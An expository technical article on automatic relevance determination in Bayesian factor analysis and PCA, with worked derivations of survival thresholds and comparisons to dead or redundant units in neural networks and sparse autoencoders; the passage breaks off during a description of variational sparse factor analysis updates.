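# Automatic relevance determination and unused capacity in neural networks

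## Factor models, neural representations and what unused capacity means

Automatic relevance determination (ARD) is a Bayesian technique for finding how many components a model needs. The modeller starts with more components than seem necessary and gives each one its own prior variance, which the fitting procedure can shrink until the component contributes nothing. Statisticians have used ARD to choose the number of factors in factor analysis, the number of principal components, and the relevant inputs to a neural network. Neural networks also end up with idle parts when their training isn't designed to produce them. Determining whether a component that looks switched off is really unused is harder than it sounds, partly because "unused" has several meanings.

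### The factor model

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many observed variables through a few hidden ones. Suppose a school records four exam marks for each pupil: algebra, geometry, reading and writing. Pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry, and reading goes with writing, so perhaps two hidden abilities lie behind the four marks. The model for one pupil is

$$y = Lf + \text{noise}$$

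The vector $y$ holds the four marks, measured from the class average, and $f$ holds the pupil's values on the two hidden variables, called factors. The matrix $L$ holds the loadings, which are the weights that connect factors to exams, with one column per factor. In this example, the loadings are (0.9, 0.1) for algebra, (0.8, 0.2) for geometry, (0.2, 0.8) for reading and (0.1, 0.9) for writing. A pupil with $f = (1, -0.5)$ then has an expected algebra mark of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85 and an expected writing mark of −0.35. Actual marks scatter around these values, and each exam has its own noise variance. The noise precision is one divided by that variance, so a variance of 0.2 means a precision of 5. Marks tend to fall closer to their expected values when the precision is higher.

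By convention, the factors are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The covariance matrix of the marks is then $LL^\top$ plus a diagonal matrix of noise variances, so the covariance between two different exams depends only on the loadings. For algebra and geometry, it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The modeller still has to pick the number of factors. A model with too few has to discard real covariance as noise, as the thesis chapter *Variational Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers* explains, and one with too many fits spurious correlations.

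Choosing the number of factors does not make the loadings $L$ unique. Multiplying $L$ by any rotation matrix $U$ leaves the covariance unchanged, because $LU(LU)^\top = LL^\top$. If we rotate the exam example by 45 degrees, every exam loads 0.71 on the first factor, and the loadings on the second factor are 0.57, 0.42, −0.42 and −0.57. These loadings suggest one general ability plus a contrast between mathematics and language, rather than two separate abilities. Under this model, no number of exam marks can show which interpretation is correct.

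### Evidence and its penalty on flexibility

A Bayesian modeller treats the loadings as unknown and puts a probability distribution over them. Write $\theta$ for all the unknowns and $y$ for the whole data set. The prior $p(\theta)$ describes what is plausible before seeing the data, the posterior $p(\theta \mid y)$ what is plausible afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y)}, \qquad p(y) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

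The denominator $p(y)$ is the evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Adding a factor never worsens the best achievable fit, but it can lower the evidence. A model's probabilities over all possible data sets must sum to one, and a more flexible model spreads them over more data sets, which can leave less probability for the observed data.

Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, estimated the evidence of four models on every possible data set in a small problem. Each data set labels the nine points of a three-by-three grid +1 or −1, so there are 512 data sets. Three of the models draw a soft straight boundary across the grid, using one, two or three weights. In one data set, the labels depend only on horizontal position. Some settings of the three-weight model give those labels a higher probability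 than any setting of the two-weight model can, but the two-weight model has more evidence because the three-weight model puts much of its probability on other data sets. The one-weight model, which can only use horizontal position, has more evidence than either.

The fourth model has no parameters and gives every data set a probability of 1/512. It does badly on the orderly patterns but has the highest evidence on a pattern that no straight line fits. So the penalty depends on how widely a model spreads its predictions, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to it. In factor analysis, an extra factor therefore lowers the evidence only to the extent that its prior lets it affect the model's predictions. A factor whose prior fixes its loadings at zero doesn't lower the evidence, and ARD exploits this.

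### Variational inference

For a factor model with unknown loadings, the evidence integral is intractable. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, review a common way around this. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member $q$ of some simpler family $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions:

$$q^* = \arg\min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid y)\big)$$

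The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they match. Nobody can compute this one directly, since it contains the unknown evidence. Maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) has the same solution:

$$\log p(y) \;\ge\; \mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The first term increases as the model fits the data better, and the second penalizes $q$ for moving away from the prior. The gap between the bound and the true log evidence equals the divergence between $q$ and the posterior.

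The most common simple family is the mean-field one, which treats the unknowns as independent of one another:

$$q(\theta) = \prod_j q_j(\theta_j)$$

A mean-field approximation is known to underestimate the variance of correlated parameters. If two parameters are strongly correlated, their posterior is shaped like a long, thin diagonal ellipse, and the approximation $q$ cannot tilt to match it. The divergence becomes very large when $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so the best fit is a small upright ellipse inside the diagonal one, with the right centre but too little variance. For two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9, the approximation keeps only 19% of each variable's true variance.

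People also use the bound in place of the evidence to choose between models. Blei and colleagues warned that this sometimes works in practice but has no justification in theory. *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* (2023) later provided convergence results for the mean-field approximation and used them to support a selection criterion based on the bound. This weakens the objection, but the gap between bound and evidence can still differ between two models, in which case the bound may favour the wrong one.

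### Neurons, directions and two kinds of autoencoder

A neuron in an artificial network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. For a given input, the activations of all the neurons in a layer form the activation vector. A direction is a fixed pattern across that vector (for example, neuron 3 up and neuron 7 down by half as much), and a network can represent a property of its input by how much of that pattern is present. The network learns these directions during training, without anyone specifying them in advance.

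Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation vector as $h = Wf$, a sum of feature directions weighted by the feature values. This is the factor model with $h$ in place of $y$, $W$ in place of $L$ and no noise term. Factor analysis uses fewer factors than observed variables, but a network may store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Researchers also usually assume that most features are zero on any one input, which factor analysis does not assume.

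The rotation problem also applies to neural representations. Shi and colleagues describe two features, each stored on its own neuron. Rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. If the layer used only one of those rotated directions, both neurons would be active even though half the layer's capacity was unused, so counting silent neurons would not reveal the unused capacity.

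A variational autoencoder (VAE) is roughly a factor model with a neural network in place of the loading matrix. An encoder network turns each input into a distribution over hidden variables called latents, and a decoder network approximately reconstructs the input from a sample of that distribution. Training maximises the evidence lower bound. If a latent dimension improves reconstruction by less than its KL penalty, training can push its distribution back to the prior on every input, so it carries no information. This is called posterior collapse.

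A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on the activation vectors of another network. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top z + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, and $z$ is a longer vector in which the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, for instance by keeping only the few dozen largest. Each entry of $z$ is a latent with its own direction, and the directions together make up the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction matches one concept a person can recognise. They have to choose the dictionary size before training the SAE, without knowing how many features the network has, just as a factor analyst has to choose the number of factors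 without knowing the true number.

### Four meanings of "unused"

A unit may be dead on a sample, meaning that it never activated on the inputs tested. Dead units limit how much a dictionary can represent. Simon and colleagues note that a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% of them dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts. However, a unit that is dead on one sample may still activate on other inputs. In the experiments of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which test SAEs on artificial data, latents that met the criterion for dead still activated occasionally, but too rarely to be detected within the counting window.

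A redundant unit is active, but other units already supply what it contributes. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage. Removing all six shifts the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons leaves most predictions nearly unchanged. Ablation (removing a unit's output and measuring the change in behaviour) would therefore make all six seem unimportant if done one neuron at a time.

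Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, can also look unimportant until other heads are removed. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, including eight known backups for a name-copying task. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by removing them one at a time from the intact model, the backups come near the bottom. They come near the top once the three primary heads are gone. *Skip-It?* (2025) separates functional redundancy (performance on a task does not change without the component) from informational redundancy (the component adds no new information). A layer can be redundant in the first sense but not the second if it adds information that the task does not need.

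Other units are active but have no effect on the output. An attention head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so a head can appear active from its weights while its value vectors, and therefore its output, are close to zero. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that they could zero more than 12% of heads on average and keep accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test within 1% of the original. They selected the heads separately for each input, so the result does not identify a fixed 12% that an engineer could delete. Ablating one unit also cannot distinguish a unit without effect from a redundant one, unless its likely substitutes are removed as well.

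Finally, the data may not determine a component's role. If only one factor lies behind the exam marks, with loadings $a$, but the modeller allows two, the loading matrix with columns $a$ and $0$ fits the data, and the second factor is off. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees turns both columns into $a/\sqrt{2}$, up to sign. Both factors are now active with equal strength, but the covariance, and therefore the likelihood, is unchanged. Only the prior or the fitting method can favour one solution over the other.

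### Who needs to know

In *ELROND* (2026), on image-generating diffusion models, growing an SAE's dictionary from 2,048 to 65,536 entries raised the number of active latents only from 1,497 to 9,228. The researchers interpreted the dead entries as surplus and kept the smallest size. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports evidence against this interpretation. On the language model Qwen3-8B, tripling the dictionary raised the dead share from 77.4% to 89.4%, but scoring the latents differently at the original size lowered it from 77.4% to 28.2%, so much of the apparent surplus there was due to a fault in the method.

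Engineers who compress a model, by removing parts or storing weights less precisely, make a similar assumption. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated attention heads that carry out a simple name-retrieval task, matching the damage across models at 0.5 logits (the units of the scores that a model converts into next-word probabilities). In a model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network compensated for the whole loss. In one with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. Heads that look dispensable in a small model may therefore matter in a larger version, and this can't be detected from the small model's benchmark score.

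In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Understanding is still very incomplete. The thousands of neuron groups that Shilov and colleagues found explain at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of held-out prompts. The neurons outside those groups may take part in computations that are too spread out for the method to detect, or in others that it missed, so a safety inspector could only guess that they are spare capacity.

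There are three views of what it means when a fitting procedure switches a component off. The first is that the evidence is higher without the component, so the number that remain is an estimate of how many the data support. The second is that the approximation causes the removal, because the mean-field assumption and the KL penalty can remove components that the exact posterior would keep or leave uncertain. The third is that relevance changes from input to input, so a single on-or-off setting cannot describe a component that is idle on almost all inputs but essential on a few.

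## The view that the data decide: how ARD switches off a factor

If a fitting procedure sets each component's prior variance to maximise the evidence, any component whose variance ends up at zero improved the fit too little to make up for its flexibility. This is a good reason to treat ARD's output as a finding about the data, provided the procedure does maximise the evidence. The argument is weaker for the original ARD method for hidden factors, which takes a computational shortcut that changes which factors it keeps.

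### Irrelevant inputs to a neural network

ARD began with the inputs to neural networks. In *Bayesian Non-linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, MacKay describes using it to win a contest that the American heating and refrigeration engineers' society held in 1992 and 1993. Entrants received four months of hourly weather readings for a building and had to predict its use of electricity, cooling water and hot water over the next 54 days. Nobody knew which readings mattered or how many hours of history to include. Giving the network every possible input is risky because a finite data set always contains chance correlations between irrelevant inputs and the target, and an ordinary network will fit them.

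MacKay's solution was to give each input its own precision. All the weights leading out of input $c$ share a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision $\alpha_c$, and the procedure re-estimates the precisions during training with the rule

$$\alpha_c = \frac{\gamma_c}{\sum_{i \in c} w_i^2}, \qquad \gamma_c = k_c - \alpha_c \sum_{i \in c} \mathrm{Var}(w_i \mid y)$$

Here $k_c$ is the number of weights in the group, and $\gamma_c$ is the number of them that the data determine well. For an input with eight weights and a precision of 2 (a prior variance of 0.5), suppose the data have narrowed each weight's variance to 0.01. Then $\gamma_c$ is 8 − 2 × (8 × 0.01) = 7.84, so nearly all eight count as well determined. If each variance is still 0.45, the data have added little to the prior, and $\gamma_c$ is only 0.8. The rule sets the prior variance to the sum of the squared weights divided by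 $\gamma_c$. An input with small weights therefore gets a high precision, which makes its weights smaller still.

MacKay optimised 28 such constants at once in each network. To see how much ARD had helped, he continued training the networks with only three shared constants. Their error on held-out data rose by 5% to 30%. The difference was less clear on the competition's own test data. ARD reduced the typical electricity error from 71.2 to 64.7 and the cooling-water error from 0.668 to 0.642, but raised the hot-water error from 0.495 to 0.532. He suspected that ARD had helped most by showing him which inputs to include, especially those with long time delays.

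Relevances need careful interpretation. In the hot-water networks, current humidity came out as irrelevant, while its average over the last 72 hours was relevant. Current humidity may have no bearing on hot-water use, or it may be redundant because the average already supplies whatever it could add.

Neal, in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, used Monte Carlo sampling instead of MacKay's Gaussian approximation, and also found the Bayesian approach effective at determining which inputs are relevant. He concluded that a modeller need not use a small network just because the data set is small. Deliberately fitting a factor model with too many factors relies on the same idea. Lawrence (2001), in *Node Relevance Determination*, used a related prior to learn the structure of a multi-layer network.

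### The exact rule for a single weight

In the simplest setting for ARD, the output is a weighted sum of fixed features and each weight has its own precision. *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (Tipping, 2001) works out this case in full. With Gaussian noise, the weights can be integrated out exactly, so the evidence for any set of precisions has a closed-form formula. During fitting, many precisions grow without limit and their weights become exactly zero.

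In one test, Tipping used a standard artificial problem with ten inputs, five of which have no effect on the target. When his program also learned a separate scale for each input, it suppressed those five and the prediction error fell from 2.80 to 0.27.

Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, then found the exact condition for removal. Let $\phi_i$ be the vector of feature $i$'s values on the training examples, $y$ the vector of targets, and $C_{-i}$ the covariance that the model predicts for the targets when feature $i$ is absent. Two numbers decide the matter:

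$$S_i = \phi_i^\top C_{-i}^{-1} \phi_i, \qquad Q_i = \phi_i^\top C_{-i}^{-1} y$$

$Q_i$ measures how well the feature accounts for what the other features leave unexplained, and $S_i$ measures how much the feature spreads out the model's predictions. Given the other precisions, the evidence has only one maximum. If $Q_i^2 > S_i$, the maximum is at the finite precision $S_i^2/(Q_i^2 - S_i)$. Otherwise it is at an infinite precision, which is the same as deleting the feature.

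The strongest argument that the data decide is that this condition depends on the data and the rest of the model, not on the path the algorithm took. Deletion is also reversible, since a program can compute $Q_i$ and $S_i$ for a deleted feature and restore it if that would raise the evidence. Tipping had already run a check of this kind at the end of his fits and found no deletion that he should undo.

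However, maximizing the evidence can keep many useless features. When the features are orthogonal, $Q_i^2 > S_i$ means that the ordinary least-squares estimate of the weight is larger in magnitude than its standard error. An estimate that is only Gaussian noise passes that test about 32% of the time. Rudy and Sapsis (2020), in *Sparse Methods for Automatic Relevance Determination*, derived this rate and confirmed it on problems with 250 features, only 25 of which had any effect. At that rate, around 71 of the 225 useless features survive. Reducing the noise doesn't lower the rate, because the estimates and their standard errors shrink together. The surviving useless weights do become tiny, so the predictions converge on the right answer even though the number of active features does not. Rudy and Sapsis therefore recommend an extra step, such as a small cut-off below which a weight counts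 as zero.

### Bishop's version for hidden factors

Factor models are harder, because the features are hidden and the procedure has to learn them too. Bishop, in *Bayesian PCA*, carried ARD over to principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. In its probabilistic form, PCA is the factor model with one restriction, which is that every observed variable has the same noise variance $s^2$. Bishop starts with the largest useful number of factors, one fewer than the number of observed variables $d$. Each column $w_i$ of the loading matrix $L$ then gets its own precision:

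$$p(L \mid \alpha) = \prod_{i=1}^{d-1} \left(\frac{\alpha_i}{2\pi}\right)^{d/2} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2\right)$$

All the loadings of a factor share one precision, so ARD removes the factor as a whole. A separate precision for each loading would give element-wise sparsity, where a factor can lose some loadings and keep others. The precisions are updated with MacKay's rule, $\alpha_i = \gamma_i / \lVert w_i \rVert^2$, with $\gamma_i$ now between 0 and $d$.

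Calculating $\gamma_i$ requires the posterior variances of all the loadings, which means building and inverting a large matrix at every step. Bishop avoided this by setting $\gamma_i = d$, which assumes that the data determine every loading well. He pointed out that columns without enough support from the data then go to zero.

Assuming $\gamma_i = d$ is reasonable for a strong factor but wrong for a weak one. Under the full rule, a column that the data don't support has a small $\gamma_i$, so its precision rises slowly or settles at a finite value. With $\gamma_i$ fixed at $d$, a shrinking column always gets a higher precision, which shrinks it further.

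Bishop also mentions two alternatives, Monte Carlo sampling and variational inference. *Variational Principal Components* (1999) develops the second.

### The hidden penalty, and why duplicate columns merge

Eliminating the precisions shows what the shortcut optimises. The part of the objective that involves one column and its precision is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2 + \tfrac{d}{2}\ln \alpha_i$$

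This is largest at $\alpha_i = d/\lVert w_i \rVert^2$, which is Bishop's update. Putting that value back in leaves a constant and the term $-\tfrac{d}{2}\ln \lVert w_i \rVert^2$. So the algorithm is maximising the ordinary log likelihood minus a penalty of

$$\frac{d}{2}\sum_i \ln \lVert w_i \rVert^2$$

The logarithm in the penalty explains why duplicate columns merge. When a single real factor lies behind the four exam marks, the likelihood is the same whether one column holds all the loadings or two parallel columns share them, but the penalty differs. Relative to a common constant, it is −2.8 when the two columns have equal squared length, −4.8 when the split is 90 to 10, and −9.2 when it is 99 to 1. It falls without limit as the smaller column shrinks to zero, so one column ends up with all the loadings and the other switches off.

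When two features in a regression are identical, the logarithmic penalty would push one of their weights to zero. This is useful because the likelihood does not settle how to divide the weight between them, but the result comes from the penalty rather than the data. Tipping considered this case and found that the evidence depends only on the sum of the two prior variances, so it is the same whether the model keeps either feature alone or splits that total equally between them.

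The same penalty also goes to minus infinity as any column shrinks to zero, whatever the data are, so on paper the best solution is always to delete everything. A useful answer has to be a local optimum some distance from zero. Tipping met this problem for single weights, where integrating out the precisions, with a prior that is flat on a logarithmic scale, leaves a penalty of $\ln |w_i|$ per weight. This is the penalty above with $d = 1$, and setting $\gamma_i = d$ applies the same objective to whole columns. Tipping decided against maximising the single-weight objective because it has many separate peaks, and the peaks are unrepresentative of where most of the probability lies.

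With orthogonal features, the two rules can be compared on a single weight $w$ with least-squares estimate $z$, both measured in standard errors. Under the penalty, a nonzero $w$ has to satisfy $w^2 - zw + 1 = 0$, which is possible only if $|z| \geq 2$. The full evidence only requires $|z|$ to exceed 1, so it keeps a weight with an estimate of 1.5 standard errors, while the penalty sets that weight to zero. The penalty's stricter threshold isn't necessarily worse, because it would admit about 5% of useless features, compared with 32% under the full evidence.

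### How strong does a factor have to be?

Bishop doesn't give a condition for a factor to survive, but one follows from his updates. The derivation assumes that the noise variance $s^2$ is known and that the column $w$ lies along a principal direction of the data, where the sample variance is $\lambda$.

His algorithm alternates between estimating the factor's values from the current loadings and re-estimating the loadings from those values. With $N$ data points and $M = \lVert w \rVert^2 + s^2$, one full round replaces $w$ by

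$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{N\lambda / M}{N s^2/M + N\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2/M^2 + s^2\alpha}\; w$$

If $w$ is zero, it stays at zero. For a nonzero solution, the fraction has to equal one. Write $x = \lVert w \rVert^2/s^2$ for the squared length in units of the noise and $r = d/N$ for the number of variables per data point. Substituting $\alpha = d/\lVert w \rVert^2$ and simplifying gives

$$1 + x + \frac{r(1+x)^2}{x} = \frac{\lambda}{s^2}$$

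Without the last term on the left, this is the ordinary maximum-likelihood answer, $\lVert w \rVert^2 = \lambda - s^2$. The extra term comes from ARD. It becomes very large when $x$ is close to zero, so the left-hand side can't go below a certain minimum, which it reaches at $x = \sqrt{r/(1+r)}$. A nonzero solution exists only if the ratio on the right is at least that minimum:

$$\frac{\lambda}{s^2} \;\ge\; \left(\sqrt{r} + \sqrt{1+r}\right)^2$$

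Bishop's first data set has 300 points in ten dimensions. The standard deviation is 1 in three directions and 0.5 in the other seven, so $s^2$ is 0.25 and $r$ is 1/30. The threshold is 1.44. If the sample variance of a strong direction equals its true value of 1, its ratio is 4 and the factor survives easily. Solving the equation gives $x = 2.83$, or $\lVert w \rVert^2 \approx 0.71$, which is slightly below the maximum-likelihood value of 0.75. (As a check, 1 + 2.83 + 14.65/(30 × 2.83) comes to 4.00.)

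The equation has a second solution at $\lVert w \rVert^2 \approx 0.003$. A column that starts below this value shrinks to zero even though its direction is real, so the column needs a sensible starting point.

With 20 data points, $r$ is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 3.73, so the algorithm deletes a real direction whose sample variance is three times the noise variance.

Whether that deletion is a mistake depends on how large a ratio noise alone can produce. *Automatic PCA Dimension Selection for High Dimensional Data and Small Sample Sizes* (Hoyle, 2008) gives a result from random matrix theory. When $d$ and $N$ are both large, the largest sample variance that pure noise produces is $s^2(1+\sqrt{r})^2$.

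| Data points, with ten variables | Ratio a factor needs to survive | Largest ratio from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.73 | 2.91 |
| 100 | 1.86 | 1.73 |
| 300 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

The survival threshold is above the noise limit for every value of $r$, because $\sqrt{1+r}$ is always greater than 1. This is a real point in favour of Bishop's algorithm, since a direction that consists only of noise should rarely survive if the noise variance is right. (Rarely rather than never, because ten dimensions is not many and real samples scatter around the limit.)

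ARD removes factors whose sample ratios fall between the two columns, even though the data contain some sign of them. By Hoyle's formula, a direction whose true variance is twice the noise typically has a sample ratio of 3.0 at 20 points. That is just above the highest ratio noise should produce and well below the ratio at which ARD keeps the factor.

No method can detect a direction that is too weak relative to the noise. Hoyle describes a transition below which a direction no longer shows up in the sample variances. With 20 points and ten variables, this happens when the direction's true variance is less than about 1.7 times the noise. A factor that ARD has switched off could therefore be absent, undetectable in a sample of that size, or detectable but too weak for this particular rule to keep.

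### What Bishop found

On the data set of 300 points, Bishop's algorithm started with nine columns, correctly kept three and suppressed the other six. Ordinary maximum likelihood left all nine columns active.

His second experiment used ten directions with standard deviations falling from 1.0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.1. No two variances are equal, so there is no sharp line between signal and noise, and with unlimited data the method should keep all nine available factors. The average number it kept rose with the number of data points. This is consistent with the threshold formula, in which the required ratio falls towards 1 as $N$ grows. The number of surviving factors is therefore hard to describe as a property of the system that produced the data, because it depends on how many factors a sample of that size can support.

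The third experiment tested prediction from 20 points in ten dimensions, with five real directions. Bishop's method kept 5.2 factors on average over ten runs, and its log likelihood on new data was close to that of the best fixed number, five. This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because the weakest real direction had a standard deviation of 0.2 against 0.04 for the noise. That is a variance ratio of 25, well above the threshold of 3.73 at that sample size. None of the three experiments shows what happens to a real factor close to the threshold.

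Bishop also modelled 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits with a mixture of PCA models, each of which could have its own number of factors. Searching every combination of sizes would have taken too long, so for maximum likelihood he gave all the models in a mixture the same size and tried 90 settings. ARD needed nine settings and had a slightly better log likelihood on the test images, −293 compared with −295. But it hardly pruned here, as the six models in the best mixture each kept between 54 and 63 of a possible 63 factors.

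### Calculating the evidence for each size

The alternative to shrinking columns is to calculate the evidence for one factor, two factors, three factors and so on, and pick the highest. In 2000 Minka, in *Automatic choice of dimensionality for PCA*, showed how to do this quickly. The difficulty is the integral over all possible loading matrices. Minka split the loadings into directions, lengths and an irrelevant rotation. He integrated the rotation out exactly and handled the rest with Laplace's method, which replaces the function inside an integral with a Gaussian around its peak. The result depends only on the sample variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ along the principal directions. A cruder version, which drops every term that doesn't grow with $N$, shows the structure:

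$$\ln p(y \mid k) \approx -\frac{N}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\lambda_j - \frac{N(d-k)}{2}\ln \hat{v}_k - \frac{m_k + k}{2}\ln N$$

Here $\hat{v}_k$ is the average of the variances left over after $k$ factors, and $m_k = dk - k(k+1)/2$ is the number of parameters needed to specify $k$ directions. The first two terms measure fit and the third is the penalty.

For Bishop's 300 points, if the sample variances equal the true ones, the formula gives 1,227 for two factors, 1,379 for three and 1,359 for four. Two factors fit much worse than three. Four fit exactly as well as three, but their seven extra parameters lower the score by 20. Every size gets a finite score, so there is no infinitely deep minimum at zero, and the result does not depend on a starting point. If the data come from a model of this kind, the exact evidence is also guaranteed to be highest for the right size once there are enough data.

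Minka compared seven methods, including Bishop's ARD algorithm, by counting how often each found the right number of factors in 60 simulated samples. His own method was convincingly better overall than cross-validation and the other published methods. ARD might do worse partly because of its survival threshold. Minka's first test used 100 points in ten dimensions, and the weakest real direction had twice the variance of the noise. That direction would typically show a sample ratio of about 2.2, close enough to the threshold of 1.86 that ARD would occasionally delete a real factor because of ordinary sampling variation.

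The weak point of direct calculation is the approximation to the integral. Hoyle tested Minka's formula on simulated data with three real directions and found that it became less accurate as the number of variables grew relative to the number of samples. In genetics, 10,000 variables and 100 samples are not unusual. Laplace's method assumes a large sample, and the terms it leaves out add up when there are so many directions to integrate over. Hoyle's improved approximation integrates over the many direction parameters before locating the peak and was substantially more accurate.

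The right number of factors also depends on what it is for. On 301 photographs of faces, Minka's method chose 120 dimensions, far too many for a useful summary of a face. He took this as a sign that PCA is a poor model of how face images arise. The evidence indicates how many factors help this type of model describe the data, and if the model is wrong, the extra factors may be making up for its faults. Minka also thought that ARD might do better than his method for prediction, since it blends different sizes instead of choosing one.

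### Guarantees for the fitting procedure

Later theoretical results are more favourable to ARD's objective than to the algorithms people use to optimise it. These results concern regression with fixed features, where the evidence can be computed exactly, so they don't automatically apply to hidden factors.

Wipf and Nagarajan (2007), in *A New View of Automatic Relevance Determination*, proved that maximising the evidence over the precisions is equivalent to penalising the weights directly with a particular function. Unlike most penalties, this one depends on the features and the noise level, and it usually can't be split into a separate term for each weight. They also studied noiseless problems with more features than measurements, where many combinations of weights fit the data perfectly. If one of those combinations uses fewer features than all the others, it is ARD's best solution. A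 penalty that treats each weight separately can match this only if it has at least as many false optima (points where an algorithm can get stuck) as ARD. When the features are orthogonal, ARD's objective has no false optima.

Reaching the best solution is difficult. Wipf and Nagarajan showed that the two standard update rules, MacKay's and expectation maximisation (EM), stop whenever a prior variance reaches zero, even if zero is the wrong value. They proposed an algorithm that instead solves a series of simpler problems, and proved that it always converges to a local minimum of the negative log evidence or, rarely, to a saddle point. Timans, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2026) compare the options in *Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood*. EM never makes the objective worse, while MacKay's rule is faster but has no such guarantee, although the two behaved similarly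 in their experiments. None of the methods they compare is certain to find the global optimum.

All these results also assume that the noise model is right. Standard ARD gives every data point the same noise variance, so a single bad reading can distort the relevances. In Bishop's setting, with 300 points, one reading about 11.5 noise standard deviations from the mean could add enough sample variance along its own direction to keep a factor above the survival threshold, and that factor would describe a single data point. MacKay found bad readings in the building data, some caused by cold-water pipes that burst in a frost, and removed them by hand.

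Timans and colleagues automate this step by giving each data point its own noise variance and learning it from the evidence, along with the weight precisions. They tested this in a polynomial regression on 128 measurements from a motorcycle data set with six known outliers. Standard ARD identified two removable features but treated every measurement as equally reliable. Learning both sets of parameters together pruned the features similarly and also gave less weight to the noisy measurements, and the typical prediction error fell from 24.6 to 23.6.

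## Variational sparse factor analysis and the number of factors

Plain ARD can remove whole factors, but it doesn't show which variables each remaining factor affects. Biologists often want to know this as well as the number of factors. They measure the activity of thousands of genes and hope that each factor corresponds to a pathway regulating a small group of them. If so, most of a factor's loadings should be exactly zero. Sparse factor analysis therefore prunes individual loadings as well as whole factors.

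The model is hard to fit exactly. *Inference algorithms and learning theory for Bayesian sparse factor analysis* (Rattray, Stegle and colleagues, 2009) describes several algorithms for it. *A Comparison of Bayesian Inference Techniques for Sparse Factor Analysis* (Foo and Shim, 2021) compares sampling with variational inference and gives every update rule. Its simulations did not include a surplus factor, but we can work out what happens to one from the update rules.

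### A switch for every loading

Write $y_{ij}$ for variable $i$ measured on sample $j$. As in ordinary factor analysis, it is a sum of loadings times factor values, $\sum_k l_{ik} f_{kj}$, plus noise with precision $\tau_i$. The new part is a binary switch $z_{ik}$ for each loading:

$$l_{ik} = 0 \ \text{ if } z_{ik} = 0, \qquad l_{ik} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1/\alpha_k) \ \text{ if } z_{ik} = 1, \qquad P(z_{ik} = 1) = \pi_k$$

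This is a spike-and-slab prior. The spike is the probability placed on exactly zero, and the slab is the Gaussian for loadings whose switches are open. The slab's precision $\alpha_k$ is the ARD precision, shared by all of a factor's open loadings. The modeller chooses $\pi_k$, the expected fraction of open loadings. Each $\alpha_k$ has its own prior, or hyperprior, which is a gamma distribution with constants $a$ and $b$. Foo and Shim set both to 0.001, which gives a mean of 1 and a very wide spread. If every $\pi_k$ is 1, all the switches are open and the model is plain ARD.

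With 800 variables and six factors there are 4,800 switches, too many to check every combination. Foo and Shim use a mean-field approximation, but they model each loading jointly with its own switch, because a closed switch forces the loading to zero. In the approximation, switch $z_{ik}$ is open with probability $\eta_{ik}$, and an open loading is Gaussian with mean $\mu_{ik}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{ik}$.

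### One sweep of the updates

The algorithm updates one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed, and no step can lower the ELBO. Angle brackets below stand for averages under the current approximation.

It begins with the loadings. For variable $i$ and factor $k$, it subtracts what the other factors explain, which leaves a remainder $r_{ij}$ for each sample. It then regresses the remainder on the factor's values:

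$$\sigma^2_{ik} = \frac{1}{\langle\tau_i\rangle \sum_j \langle f_{kj}^2\rangle + \langle\alpha_k\rangle}, \qquad \mu_{ik} = \sigma^2_{ik}\,\langle\tau_i\rangle \sum_j \langle f_{kj}\rangle\, r_{ij}$$

The switch comes next:

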